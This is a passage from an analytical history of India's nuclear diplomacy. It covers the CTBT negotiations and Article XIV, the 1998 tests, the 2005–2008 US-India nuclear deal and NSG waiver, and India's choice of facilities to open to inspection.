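The treaty's final text came close to meeting India's 1994 standards. Russia had wanted to allow explosions of up to ten tons, Britain and France had wanted occasional safety tests, and the United States had wanted an option to withdraw after ten years, but all four gave up these demands.

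Mistry dates India's change of position to May 1995, when the NPT was extended without a commitment to disarm by a set date. India then sought that commitment in the CTBT. Domestic politics also pushed India towards refusal, because the treaty was unpopular and the election of May 1996 had produced a weak minority government. According to Mistry, India's official statements on the treaty began to stress national security and sovereignty only after the election.

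### The demand for a disarmament date

In January 1996 India proposed that the treaty should enter into force only after all its parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. Johnson (2009) explains India's reasoning in *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations. A test ban freezes weapons technology at the level each country has reached. The five nuclear-weapon states had tested for decades and India had tested once, so a ban without a deadline for eliminating their arsenals would make their lead permanent.

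John Holum, the head of the US arms control agency, responded without naming India that the threat to the test ban "masquerades as even deeper devotion to arms control" (quoted in Outlook India's *India Spells Out Its Terms*). He had a point, because the nuclear powers were almost certain to refuse the ten-year deadline, and the treaty would have restrained nobody until they accepted it. Rajiv Gandhi's disarmament plan had itself put a test ban in its first stage, before the elimination of nuclear weapons, though it also set a date for that.

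Mexico, like India, wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament, and in August 1996 it joined 27 other delegations in proposing a three-phase programme to eliminate nuclear weapons by 2020. But it supported the test ban without a timetable because it thought a norm against testing was still worth having. After the vote in New York, India's UN ambassador, Prakash Shah, claimed that almost every non-aligned speaker had raised the same objections as India, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996). If he was right, the others accepted the treaty despite these objections.

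### Laboratory work and subcritical tests

In a subcritical test, scientists use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium or uranium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. There is no nuclear explosion, but they learn how the material behaves and can improve their computer models of a warhead. The models are most useful to a country that can check them against records of real nuclear explosions, and the United States had records of about a thousand while India had records of one.

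Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT* explains that India wanted the negotiators to remove the word "explosion" from the basic ban, which would have extended it to laboratory tests and computer simulation. Arundhati Ghose, India's chief negotiator, called the draft a "nuclear weapon test explosion ban treaty". The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1996) records Egypt's agreement that the draft was only another partial ban, and Mexico's statement that it would hinder the improvement of nuclear weapons but not prevent it.

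This was probably India's best objection to the text, since the same rule left some countries with more room to work than others. But the wider ban would have been very hard to verify. Mistry points out that inspectors would have had to watch laboratories and possible test sites around the clock, which would have been extremely expensive and unacceptable to most governments. India would have had to let them into its weapons laboratories. It had not asked for a ban on subcritical tests in 1994, when Indonesia, Iran and Nigeria wanted stricter limits of this kind.

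### Inspections based on national intelligence

The CTBT provides for a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and sample the air for radioactive traces. A member that suspects a test can request an inspection of the site, based on the network's data or on its own satellites and other sensors ("national technical means"). The few countries with good sensors of their own can accuse others far more easily than they can be accused.

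India asked in 1993 for a verification system whose data would be open to all countries. Iran and China argued most plainly against the use of national technical means, the monitoring systems that countries run themselves. Iran warned in June 1996 that using them could have serious legal and political consequences, according to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996). China later complained that the treaty text did not properly distinguish between data from these national systems and data from the treaty's own monitoring network.

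Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the negotiating committee, replied that the draft already prohibited abusive requests. He also made inspections harder to approve by raising the votes required on the treaty's 51-member Executive Council from a simple majority of 26 to 30. Mistry describes this as a concession to China and says India resented getting nothing similar on Article XIV, the clause it disliked most.

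### How Article XIV works

Article XIV of the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) sets the conditions for its entry into force:

1. All 44 states listed in Annex 2 must ratify the treaty. It enters into force 180 days after the last of them does so.
2. If this has not happened three years after the treaty opened for signature, the states that have ratified can hold a conference on how to speed up the others, using measures consistent with international law.
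3. They can meet again each year. States that have signed but not ratified may attend as observers.

The conference cannot waive the first condition, and the states that have ratified the treaty cannot bring it into force among themselves. Any of the 44 can therefore block its entry into force for everyone by not ratifying it.

The drafters listed the states that took part in the Conference on Disarmament's 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors, but they were mainly concerned with the five nuclear-weapon states and India, Israel and Pakistan. Johnson shows that Britain, Russia and China insisted on binding all eight. Michael Weston, the British ambassador, argued that the treaty might take effect without the countries that mattered most if any 65 ratifications were enough, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

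In March 1996 the British delegation suggested a formula that covered just these eight states. Pakistan eagerly supported it, but many other states disliked it. Egypt and other Arab states did not want to legitimise Israel's nuclear weapons, Israel did not want more pressure over its undeclared weapons, and some nuclear-weapon states did not want to share their special status. The list of 44 included the same eight countries without singling them out. The United States had suggested a conference that could waive the requirement, and Australia had also proposed waivers, but neither proposal was adopted.

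### Whether this was coercion

India told the conference on 20 June 1996 that it could not accept the emerging treaty. On 26 June it withdrew its stations from the planned monitoring network. Two days later Ramaker presented a draft that made India's ratification a condition of entry into force. The foreign minister, Inder Kumar Gujral, complained to parliament that this condition had been "suddenly introduced" after India had announced its decision (Gujral (1996), in *Statement Re*).

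The clause was less sudden than Gujral suggested. Ghose had already objected on 20 June to the idea that the treaty might require India's ratification, and in 1994 India itself had wanted "key" countries included from the start. But Gujral was right that the drafters made the treaty depend on India after India had said it would not join. On 20 August Ghose told the conference that no sovereign country had ever before lost its right of voluntary consent to a treaty, according to a United Nations press release (1996). India also feared that the "measures" in Article XIV could mean sanctions.

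Ramaker answered both complaints. He said Article XIV left every state free to decide whether to sign and ratify, and put no legal obligation on a state that stayed out. He also understood the paragraph about measures not to refer to Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which the Security Council can impose sanctions. He seems to have been right on the law, since a treaty India has not signed does not bind it.

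Without Article XIV, India could have stayed out of the treaty while other countries went ahead with it. The article gave governments that wanted the ban a reason to press India every year until it gave in. "You are giving us a veto we do not want," Ghose said, as IPS reported. The pressure was real, though "coercion" is too strong a word for it.

Article XIV also worked against its supporters. Johnson compares it with the NPT, which needed ratification only by its three depositaries, all nuclear powers, and any 40 other states. The NPT entered into force in less than two years, and China and France joined in 1992. If it had required every nuclear-capable state to join first, it might never have taken effect. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* goes further and argues that the clause hardened India's nuclear policy. That is plausible, but India had nearly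 tested a nuclear weapon in December 1995, six months before the clause appeared.

### From Geneva to the General Assembly

India could have refused to sign the treaty without stopping other countries from adopting it. Gujral told parliament that India had warned it would oppose any language that put an obligation on it, directly or indirectly, and that it blocked the text because of Article XIV. On 16 August the negotiating committee reported that it had no consensus on the text or on sending it forward. On 22 August India also blocked a special report to the UN General Assembly.

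According to RFE/RL (1996), the American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, called India insincere and said it only wanted to keep its nuclear option. India had been fairly open about wanting to keep that option, with Ghose saying in June that it could accept no restraint on its capability while other countries kept their nuclear weapons.

On the day of India's second block, Australia wrote to the Assembly asking it to take up the treaty directly. Its ambassador, Richard Butler, introduced an identical text on 9 September on behalf of 126 sponsors. The UN General Assembly's *123rd plenary meeting* (1996) records that he accepted India's right to refuse the treaty but not its attempt to stop others from acting on their own views. He added that the manoeuvre should set no precedent. Ghose asked how anyone could negotiate in good faith at the conference if states that disliked the consensus rule could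 simply go to New York.

The Assembly voted on 10 September. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996) shows:

- **In favour:** 158, including all five nuclear-weapon states, Israel and Pakistan.
- **Against:** 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya).
- **Abstaining:** 5 (Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria and Tanzania).
- **Not voting:** 19, including North Korea.

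India declared that it would never sign "this unequal Treaty, not now, not later". The treaty opened for signature on 24 September, and all five nuclear-weapon states signed that day. Pakistan voted for the text but did not sign it. In December, a paragraph welcoming the treaty's adoption passed by 161 votes to 1, with India opposed and 5 abstentions (United Nations, 1996).

### The tests of May 1998

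The nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party, which wanted India to be openly nuclear-armed, took office in March 1998. India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistan carried out its own nuclear tests later that month.

On 6 June the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1172, which condemned the tests and demanded that both countries carry out no more. It called on them to stop developing nuclear weapons and producing material for them, and urged them to join the NPT and the CTBT without conditions. The resolution imposed no sanctions, but the United States, Japan and other countries imposed their own.

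Jaswant Singh gave India's response three days later in New York. He said that the Council had considered only the spread of weapons to new countries, and only in one arbitrarily chosen region, although the problem was global. India would discuss the CTBT, but it "could not subscribe to a treaty under duress", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Deputy Chairman of India's Planning Commission* (1998).

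India's tone on the CTBT had already softened. Right after the tests, the government said it would consider accepting some of the treaty's undertakings. In September 1998 Prime Minister Vajpayee told the United Nations that India was ready to conclude talks on joining, so that entry into force would not be delayed beyond September 1999. The text had not changed since India promised never to sign it. It still set no date for disarmament, allowed subcritical tests and listed India in Annex 2.

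The difference was that India had now tested, which is strong evidence that its need to test had mattered more in 1996 than the treaty's lack of a disarmament date. The nuclear-weapon states had also wanted to test first. France finished a last series of tests in early 1996, and China tested on 29 July, six weeks before voting for the ban. But India did more than the others to present its position as a matter of principle.

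### The moratorium

India announced a moratorium on testing in May 1998 and, as Singh (1998) wrote that August, offered to make it a legal obligation. But India never joined the CTBT. The moratorium remains a unilateral promise, and no treaty body inspects India's compliance.

Monitoring stations in other countries can detect nuclear explosions, which partly makes up for the lack of inspectors. When North Korea carried out a small test in 2006, the CTBT's network was only 60 per cent complete, yet 20 stations around the world detected it. An Indian test of similar size would be hard to hide. A very small one might escape notice or leave doubts that only a site visit could settle, and India has no duty to allow one.

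The larger difference is that India could end its moratorium immediately without breaking any treaty, although a test would put its nuclear trade at risk. Once the CTBT is in force, a party must give six months' notice before withdrawing and explain what extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, which would give other governments time to change its mind. For now, the nuclear-weapon states are not fully bound by the treaty either. Those that have signed should not defeat its purpose before it takes effect, but until then nobody can demand an inspection of their test sites under it.

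In late 2026, thirty years after the Assembly's vote, the treaty is still not in force. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which left nine of the 44 required ratifications missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed, while the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified. India has announced no nuclear test since May 1998. It has also softened its opposition at the United Nations. According to the CTBTO's *Record number of countries back CTBT resolution*, India abstained when the Assembly later voted 184 to 1 to urge the remaining states to join. North Korea cast the only vote against.

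## The exchange of nuclear trade for inspections, 2005–2008

By the mid-2000s India was running short of uranium. Its mines produced about 300 tonnes a year, but its nuclear programme needed about 475, according to *Reshaping the U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal to Lessen the Nonproliferation Losses* (Arms Control Today, 2008). Power stations needed about 430 tonnes. The CIRUS and Dhruva reactors, which made plutonium for weapons, needed about 35, and a plant that enriched uranium for submarine fuel needed about 10.

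The government kept the two weapons reactors fully fuelled and let the power stations run short of uranium. The power stations' load factor, the share of their maximum output they deliver, had risen from 60 per cent in 1995 to 85 per cent in 2001–02. It then fell in 2008–10 for lack of uranium, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*. New reactors would soon raise uranium demand to about 600 tonnes. Without imports or more mining, India would have had to shut about half the reactors that ran on its own uranium, or run them all at half power.

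India had more uranium in the ground, but poor planning and environmental protests had held back mining. Subhinder Thakur, the chief strategist of the state nuclear power company, told Arms Control Today that the mismatch was "temporary". If he was right, permanent inspections were a large concession to make over a shortage that India could have waited out. But the government also wanted 20,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020, and Homi Bhabha had estimated that the country's own uranium could support only about 10,000, so more mining could have ended the shortage without meeting that target.

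The two American-built reactors at Tarapur needed enriched uranium from abroad. The United States had agreed to supply it but stopped after a change in American policy, and India turned to France, China and then Russia. In late 2004, Russia declined to send more, in deference to the NSG.

In *Indo-US Nuclear Agreement and IAEA Safeguards*, published in an Indian defence journal, Ramachandran (2005) judged that India's critical need was fuel and that foreign reactors would add only marginally to its own. He thought the Indian government cared less about fuel than about being treated as a nuclear-weapon state. The negotiations that followed gave India the fuel but only part of that status.

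### The Joint Statement of July 2005

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush received Prime Minister Manmohan Singh in Washington. Bush and Singh (2005), in *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh*, set out what each would do. Bush would ask Congress to change American law and would work with allies to change the international rules, so that India could have "full civil nuclear energy cooperation". He also promised prompt consideration of fuel for Tarapur. Singh promised that India would:

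- separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards;
- sign an Additional Protocol for the civilian facilities;
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests;
- work with the United States towards a treaty to end the production of weapon material;
- keep enrichment and reprocessing technology away from states that lacked it;
- tighten its export controls and follow the guidelines of the NSG and of the suppliers' group for missile technology.

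Several of these commitments required little change from India. It had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, and it had just passed a law controlling exports related to weapons of mass destruction. The substantial concessions were separating its civilian and military nuclear facilities, accepting inspections of the civilian ones and signing an Additional Protocol. Bush could promise only to try to open nuclear trade with India, because the decisions belonged to Congress and the other supplier countries.

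The statement also gave India some of the language of equality that it had wanted since the 1960s. India would have the same responsibilities and benefits as "other leading countries with advanced nuclear technology, such as the United States". Ramachandran pointed out that nobody had defined this category. Indian officials took the phrase to mean that India, like the five nuclear-weapon states, could put a facility under safeguards and later take it out again. Robert Joseph, a senior American arms control official, told Congress that the United States would not accept such withdrawals and that the safeguards had to be permanent.

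Each government reassured its own public. Nicholas Burns, an American under secretary of state, told reporters that the United States was not recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state, while Singh told parliament that nothing in the statement limited India's weapons programme, as the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, reported. Both statements were accurate, because the United States had offered India much of the trade that went with nuclear-weapon status without the legal title, and had not asked for a limit on warheads in return. The Carnegie Endowment called the offer a "sweeping reversal" of American and international policy.

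### Why each step waited for another

India did not want to open its reactors to inspectors before it could buy fuel, and the U.S. Congress did not want to permit exports before India had accepted inspections. The two governments and Congress therefore split the exchange into steps.

| Date | Step | What had to come first | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2006 | Bush signs the Hyde Act, which allows a conditional exemption for India | India's Separation Plan of March 2006, as a sign of good faith | Either house of Congress |
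| July 2007 | Negotiators finish the 123 Agreement on US–Indian nuclear trade | The Hyde Act, which showed what Congress would accept | Either government |
| 1 August 2008 | The IAEA Board approves the safeguards agreement | The consent of India's governing coalition | The coalition's allies, or a majority of the Board |
| 6 September 2008 | The NSG grants its waiver | The Board's approval | Any one of 45 governments |
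| 1 October 2008 | Congress finishes approving the 123 Agreement | The Board's approval and the NSG waiver | Either house of Congress |
| 10 October 2008 | The two governments sign the 123 Agreement | Approval by Congress | Either government |
| 2 February 2009 | India signs the safeguards agreement | In India's view, access to trade | India |

India left its own legal commitment until last. The Hyde Act allowed this because it required India and the IAEA to complete only the steps "prior to signature" before Congress voted. India could therefore show Congress and the suppliers a finished text that the Board had approved, and still withdraw if either refused.

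Congress had required the NSG to decide first, and this order also weakened Congress's position. Once the NSG had granted its waiver, France and Russia could sell to India regardless of what Congress did, and France signed a nuclear agreement with India on 30 September, a day before the Senate voted. By then a rejection by Congress would have hurt American companies more than India.

### The Hyde Act

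American law, like the NSG's rules, made full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Congress agreed to allow an exception for India in the *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006*, known as the Hyde Act. The House passed its bill by 359 votes to 68 in July 2006 and the Senate passed its version by 85 to 12 in November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation*.

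The president could exempt India only after determining that seven things had happened. Most were steps India had promised in 2005. The timing depended on two of them: India and the IAEA had to have a permanent safeguards agreement ready for signature, and the NSG had to have agreed by consensus to allow the trade.

Congress also put limits on the exemption. It would lapse if the president determined that India had exploded another nuclear device. American firms could export equipment for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production only to a multinational plant or to a programme for fuel technology less suited to weapons. Exports would normally stop if an Indian person or company made a significant transfer of nuclear or missile technology that broke the suppliers' guidelines. The president had to report every year on India's uranium mining, its production of weapon material, and whether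 imported uranium had affected the rate at which it made weapons.

Critics in Washington had wanted more from India. Arms Control Today proposed that India sign the CTBT and accept a limit on its weapon material. Congress made it American policy to seek a halt to the production of such material in India, Pakistan and China, but did not make the trade conditional on a halt. India would have refused such a condition, and Congress evidently preferred a deal without it to no deal.

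Part of the Act had uncertain force from the day Bush signed it. In *Statement on Signing the Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy*, Bush (2006) declined to adopt the policy statements in section 103, which contained the limit on India's fuel reserve and the aim of stopping other countries from supplying India if the United States stopped. His objection did not apply to the rule on nuclear tests, which was in section 106.

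### The terms of the 123 Agreement

The bilateral agreement is called the 123 Agreement after section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, which governs nuclear cooperation with other countries. The two governments published it in August 2007 in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007). It runs for 40 years from December 2008 and then renews for ten years at a time unless one side gives notice.

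**Fuel supply.** With Tarapur in mind, India wanted protection against another change of policy in Washington. The United States agreed to work for India's full access to the world fuel market and to take four further steps:

1. It would write assurances on fuel supply into the agreement itself.
2. It would help India to seek a fuel supply agreement with the IAEA.
3. It would support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to guard against disruption over the lifetime of the country's reactors.
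4. If supplies still failed, it would join India in convening friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and the United Kingdom, to restore them.

These steps are promises of diplomatic help and do not oblige the United States to deliver any uranium, so their value depends on relations between the two governments at the time. In return, India agreed to keep its civilian facilities under safeguards permanently, but reserved the right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stopped.

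A country that supplies nuclear fuel normally decides whether the buyer may reprocess it. India wanted the plutonium for its breeder reactors, and American-origin fuel had been piling up at Tarapur for nearly 40 years. The United States consented in advance, on condition that India built a new plant solely for safeguarded material and used the plutonium only in safeguarded facilities. The two governments also had to agree on detailed procedures within a year of starting talks. According to *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (Chellaney, 2010), the procedures allowed two such plants, but India would have to wait years for the first. Either government can suspend the arrangement in exceptional circumstances.

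Either side may end the agreement on one year's written notice with reasons, after consultations. It may stop cooperating earlier if it decides that the consultations cannot settle the matter. It may also demand the return of the fuel and equipment it supplied, and of the plutonium made with them, but must first pay fair market value and the costs of removal. The safeguards and the ban on military use continue as long as supplied items stay in India.

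Brahma Chellaney, an Indian strategic analyst, attacked these clauses as soon as the text appeared. He argued in *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released* (Chellaney, 2007) that the United States had gained absolute rights to end cooperation at will and to take back everything it had supplied. He was largely right about ending cooperation, because the side that wants to leave decides whether consultations have failed. But the right of return is not absolute in practice, because compensation and the difficulty of moving used fuel would make it expensive to exercise. Although the clauses formally apply equally to both governments, they favour the supplier, which in practice meant the United States.

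### Where the statute and the agreement differ

| Issue | Hyde Act | 123 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| An Indian nuclear test | The exemption lapses once the president determines that India has tested | No mention of tests; either side may end cooperation after consultations |
| Size of India's fuel reserve | In line with "reasonable reactor operating requirements" | Enough to guard against disruption over the reactors' lifetime |
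| Other suppliers, if American supply stops | The United States should try to stop them too, if it ended exports under its own law | The United States should help to find replacements |
| Enrichment and reprocessing equipment | Only for multinational or specially designed programmes | Possible after an amendment to the agreement |
| Iran | The United States should secure India's help in isolating it | No mention |

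Negotiators had worded the agreement vaguely enough for each government to defend it at home. Both sides must consider whether the event that led to termination, such as a nuclear test, was a response to "a changed security environment" or to similar actions by other states. India could cite that clause if it tested after Pakistan or China did. The United States would have to consider the argument but would not have to accept it.

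The contradiction over other suppliers would matter most. If a commercial dispute interrupted deliveries, the United States could help India find another seller without violating the Hyde Act. But if India had tested a nuclear device, the Act's policy would be to stop other countries from selling to India, just when it would most want the friendly suppliers to meet.

American statutes bind the officials who issue American export licences, though not India, and under the agreement each side follows its own laws in implementing it. The U.S. Congress left little doubt about its view in October 2008, when it approved the agreement subject to the Atomic Energy Act and the Hyde Act. American exports would almost certainly stop after an Indian nuclear test, even if the agreement does not say so.

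### The confidence vote in India

Singh's coalition lacked a majority and relied on the votes of the Left Front, a group of communist parties. These parties opposed a closer partnership with the United States, and the Hyde Act gave them arguments against it. One reason Congress gave in the act for nuclear cooperation with a country outside the NPT was that the country had "a foreign policy that is congruent to that of the United States". The nationalist right also opposed the deal. Critics on both sides feared that India was giving up its freedom to test, and supporters of the thorium programme feared that cheap imported uranium would displace it.

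India's constitution did not require parliament to vote on the deal, but the Left could bring down the government. The Left's opposition delayed the safeguards agreement for most of a year after the 123 text was ready. In June 2008 newspapers reported that Singh had threatened to resign if the Left kept blocking the deal. On 8 July the Left withdrew its support because the government had decided to go ahead, and the next day India submitted the draft safeguards agreement to the IAEA.

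On 22 July the government won a confidence vote by 275 to 256, with 10 abstentions. The Samajwadi Party, a regional party that had opposed the deal, changed sides after consulting A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, a former president who had worked on India's missiles. If ten votes had shifted, the government would have fallen and the deal would probably have ended, since the Bush administration had six months left. The IAEA Board approved the safeguards agreement ten days later, although Pakistan, Iran, Ireland, Norway, Switzerland and Austria raised objections.

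### The smaller suppliers and the NSG waiver

The NSG was the hardest stage because it decides by consensus. *Gauging U.S.-Indian Strategic Cooperation* (Sokolski, 2007) had described the difficulties more than a year earlier. China wanted any exception to be wide enough for Pakistan. Sweden and others were uneasy about trade with India unless India did more to restrain its weapons programme. Several governments had privately suggested that if India tested again, all members should suspend trade until they had conferred.

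At a meeting in August 2008, the United States proposed an exemption without further conditions. According to diplomats, up to 20 of the 45 members responded with conditions. New Zealand wanted the exemption to end if India tested, wanted India to accept an Additional Protocol, and wanted limits on the technology that members could sell. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries made similar proposals. Some were taken from the Hyde Act, which the US Congress had passed, and this made them awkward for American diplomats to reject.

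The members met again from 4 to 6 September and adopted the waiver by consensus. Its text, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), dealt with each of New Zealand's demands in a weaker form:

- **Tests:** The waiver does not end automatically. If any member thinks that circumstances require it, the members will meet and act under paragraph 16 of their guidelines, which covers violations by a buyer and nuclear explosions.
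- **Additional Protocol:** The waiver records India's commitment to sign one but does not make trade wait for it.
- **Technology:** Sales of enrichment and reprocessing equipment remain subject to the guidelines' existing restraints.

The waiver allows but does not require members to export to India, and only for peaceful use in safeguarded civilian facilities. Members must tell one another which major items they have approved for India.

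The resisting governments could have vetoed the waiver, but they settled for much less than they had asked for. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, blamed "strong-arm pressure" by the United States on six governments. Pressure was probably part of the reason, but these countries also had little to gain from standing alone against the United States, Russia, France and Britain, which all supported the waiver. Arms Control Today had argued in the spring that the uranium shortage gave the suppliers "tremendous leverage". They had that leverage as a group, but most of the members with uranium or reactors to sell were not asking for conditions.

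### What India's promises added

On 5 September, with the NSG meeting deadlocked, the foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued the *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India on the Civil Nuclear Initiative* (Ministry of External Affairs, 2008) to reassure its members. He reaffirmed India's commitment to the "universal, non-discriminatory and total elimination of nuclear weapons" and recalled Rajiv Gandhi's plan of 1988. India was now using the principle it had once used against the NPT to help it gain access to nuclear trade.

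The waiver adopted the next day was "based on" a list of Indian commitments, "as reiterated by India on September 5, 2008". The list includes the testing moratorium, the separation of facilities and the promise to follow the NSG's export guidelines. The moratorium remained a unilateral promise, but India had let 45 governments cite it as a reason for their policy. If India tested, any of them could now say that this reason no longer applied. This was a modest gain for the governments that wanted conditions, and India could still describe every step as voluntary.

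The title of Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) gave Indian readers the favourable interpretation of the waiver. In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Manmohan Singh (2008) welcomed the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream". In Washington, the Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the waiver "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions".

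With the waiver in place, the exchange looked like this:

| | Gave | Got | Could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Permanent inspection of the facilities it listed as civilian; promises on tests and exports | Access to uranium and reactors; consent to reprocess; no limit on its weapons | The moratorium, at any time; the 123 Agreement, on a year's notice |
| United States | A legal exemption; diplomatic help at the NSG; fuel assurances | More Indian reactors under inspection; a chance of reactor sales; a closer partner in Asia | Its cooperation, after consultations; what it had supplied, with compensation |
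| Other NSG members | An exemption from their full-scope condition | A new market; India's promise to follow their export rules | Their own sales, at will; the exemption itself, only by consensus |

The last entry gives India some protection after a nuclear test. The United States would stop its exports, and the NSG would meet, but a decision to end all trade would need the agreement of Russia and France. The Hyde Act made it American policy to discourage members from supplying India while the group was still deliberating, which suggests that Congress did not expect the guidelines alone to stop them. India would have to judge how far its suppliers disagreed. A complete cut-off would also hurt more than in 1998, because India would have many more reactors running on foreign fuel.

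### The trade that followed

India got the uranium it had sought. In March 2006, before the waiver, Russia agreed to resume deliveries to Tarapur, and in December 2008 its state company Rosatom announced a 700-million-dollar contract to continue them. By July 2017, according to the World Nuclear Association, 14 reactors under safeguards, with a capacity of 4,380 megawatts, were running at their rated capacity on imported uranium. Another eight, with 2,400 megawatts, were running close to theirs on Indian uranium. India's nuclear output more than tripled between 2007–08 and 2024–25 while capacity only about doubled, so the reactors were producing much more for their capacity than during the shortage.

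India's nuclear capacity grew much less than planned after the agreement. In 2009 the state nuclear company aimed for 60,000 megawatts by 2032, two-thirds of it from light-water reactors, the type that foreign companies hoped to sell. In 2018 the government expected about 22,500 megawatts by 2031. India had less than 9,000 megawatts in 2026, under half of what it had once planned for 2020. Nuclear power supplied about 2 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023, down from about 3 per cent in 2008.

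Russia made almost all the foreign reactor sales. Two Russian reactors at Kudankulam, in the far south, came into service in 2013 and 2016, but they date from a 1988 deal and did not need the waiver. India began building four more there between 2017 and 2021. The American companies Westinghouse and GE Hitachi and the French company Areva also hoped to build power stations in India, but none has started construction.

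The usual explanation is accident liability. Under the international conventions, only the operator of a nuclear plant pays for an accident, so a company that sells a reactor does not risk ruin years later. Sokolski warned in 2007 that foreign vendors would want this legal protection before they sold to India. In 2010 India's parliament instead passed a law that let the operator sue the supplier if defective equipment caused an accident. The World Nuclear Association says the law is fundamentally incompatible with the conventions and limits foreign technology.

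Liability was probably not the only obstacle. Areva also sold India no reactors, although it belonged mostly to the French state, which could have carried the risk as the Russian state did. India could also build its own reactors. In May 2017 the cabinet ordered ten 700-megawatt reactors of Indian design, calling this a "fully homegrown initiative". This fits Ramachandran's 2005 judgement that India needed foreign fuel much more than foreign reactors. Imported fuel had made it easier for India to do without the reactors that American companies had expected to sell.

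The two governments tried again in 2025. In February they agreed to carry out the 123 Agreement fully, with plans for American-designed reactors in India. In December India's parliament passed the SHANTI Act, which replaced both the 2010 liability law and the 1962 law that had kept nuclear power under state control. Private companies may now build, own and operate nuclear power stations. Replacing these laws removed the two legal obstacles that American suppliers complained of most, but the price of their reactors and competition from Indian designs remain obstacles. By mid-2026 India still had no American reactor under construction. The two reactors it had most recently begun building, at Kaiga in March 2026, were Indian designs.

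## How India chose the facilities to be inspected

India could use imported fuel only in facilities that it had opened to inspectors, so both governments needed to know which ones it would open. The Joint Statement of July 2005 had left the question open. India answered it in the Separation Plan of March 2006, whose text Outlook India published. The government wrote that the choice of facilities was "solely an Indian determination."

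### The test of strategic significance

In the plan, the government claimed that India was the only state with nuclear weapons whose programme had not begun as a military one. Its weapons work grew out of research on nuclear power and remained "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme". Sarkar thinks India's early leaders wanted it that way. Whatever the reason, officials could not sort the facilities by their original purpose, so they adopted criteria of their own:

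- A facility could join the civilian list only if it would do nothing of "strategic significance" after separation.
- The overarching criterion was whether, in the government's judgement, inspections there would harm national security.
- A facility that did no strategic work would still stay off the list if it stood inside a larger strategic hub.

A civilian facility was therefore one that India had determined to be irrelevant to its strategic programme. The definition was circular, but it left the decision to India. Foreign governments that disagreed about a particular reactor could not prove their case, because the relevant facts were secrets of the weapons programme.

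The government refused to classify reactors by whether they supplied the public grid, arguing that both civilian and non-civilian reactors need a grid connection to run smoothly. A test based on visible use like this would have been easier for outsiders to check. The government also had reasons unrelated to weapons for leaving a facility out, because it wanted the separation to be cheap to carry out, acceptable to parliament and harmless to the three-stage thorium programme.

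### Fourteen reactors in, eight out

In 2006 India had 22 thermal power reactors (all its power reactors except the breeders) running or under construction. It offered 14 of them for inspection, in stages, between 2006 and 2014. The government calculated that this would raise the inspected share of thermal capacity from 19 to 65 per cent.

Much of that increase would have happened without the plan. Older agreements already covered six of the 14 reactors, two each at Tarapur, in Rajasthan and at Kudankulam, where the reactors were still under construction. Dawn's *Facts on India's N-plants* (2006), an agency report from New Delhi, put total capacity at 6,730 megawatts once all the reactors were finished. Those six, all from foreign suppliers, account for about 39 per cent of that total.

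The plan itself added eight Indian-built reactors of 220 megawatts each, or another 26 per cent. This was still a real concession, because no supplier had a claim on them and India could have kept inspectors out indefinitely.

The government did not name the eight reactors it left out of inspections. Comparing India's operating reactors with its later list of inspected ones shows that they are the first four at Kaiga (near the west coast), the two at Kalpakkam, and units 3 and 4 at Tarapur. All eight are working power reactors, and one at each site passed a full year of continuous operation in 2024-25, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Annual Report 2024-25*.

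India gave no reasons for its decisions on individual reactors. The rule about strategic hubs could explain its decision on Kalpakkam, where both of India's breeders stand. The rule doesn't fit Tarapur well, since India opened units 1 and 2 there to inspection and kept units 3 and 4 closed. It does not obviously explain the decision on Kaiga either.

The breeders' need for fuel is a more likely explanation. A breeder that uses plutonium from an inspected reactor must be inspected too, so India had to fuel any breeder it wanted to keep closed to inspectors with plutonium from uninspected reactors. Those reactors could also make plutonium for weapons.

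### Research reactors, reprocessing and enrichment

The 65 per cent figure covers only power stations. A weapons programme depends more on research reactors, reprocessing plants and enrichment plants, and India offered very few of these for inspection.

| Facility | India's decision in 2006 | Position on the IAEA's lists up to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| CIRUS research reactor | Permanent closure in 2010 | Absent |
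| Apsara research reactor | Fuel core to leave the Trombay research centre and become available for inspection in 2010 | No entry under its name |
| Dhruva research reactor | No mention | Absent |
| Fuel plants at Hyderabad | India to offer some of them by 2008 | Six present since October 2009 |
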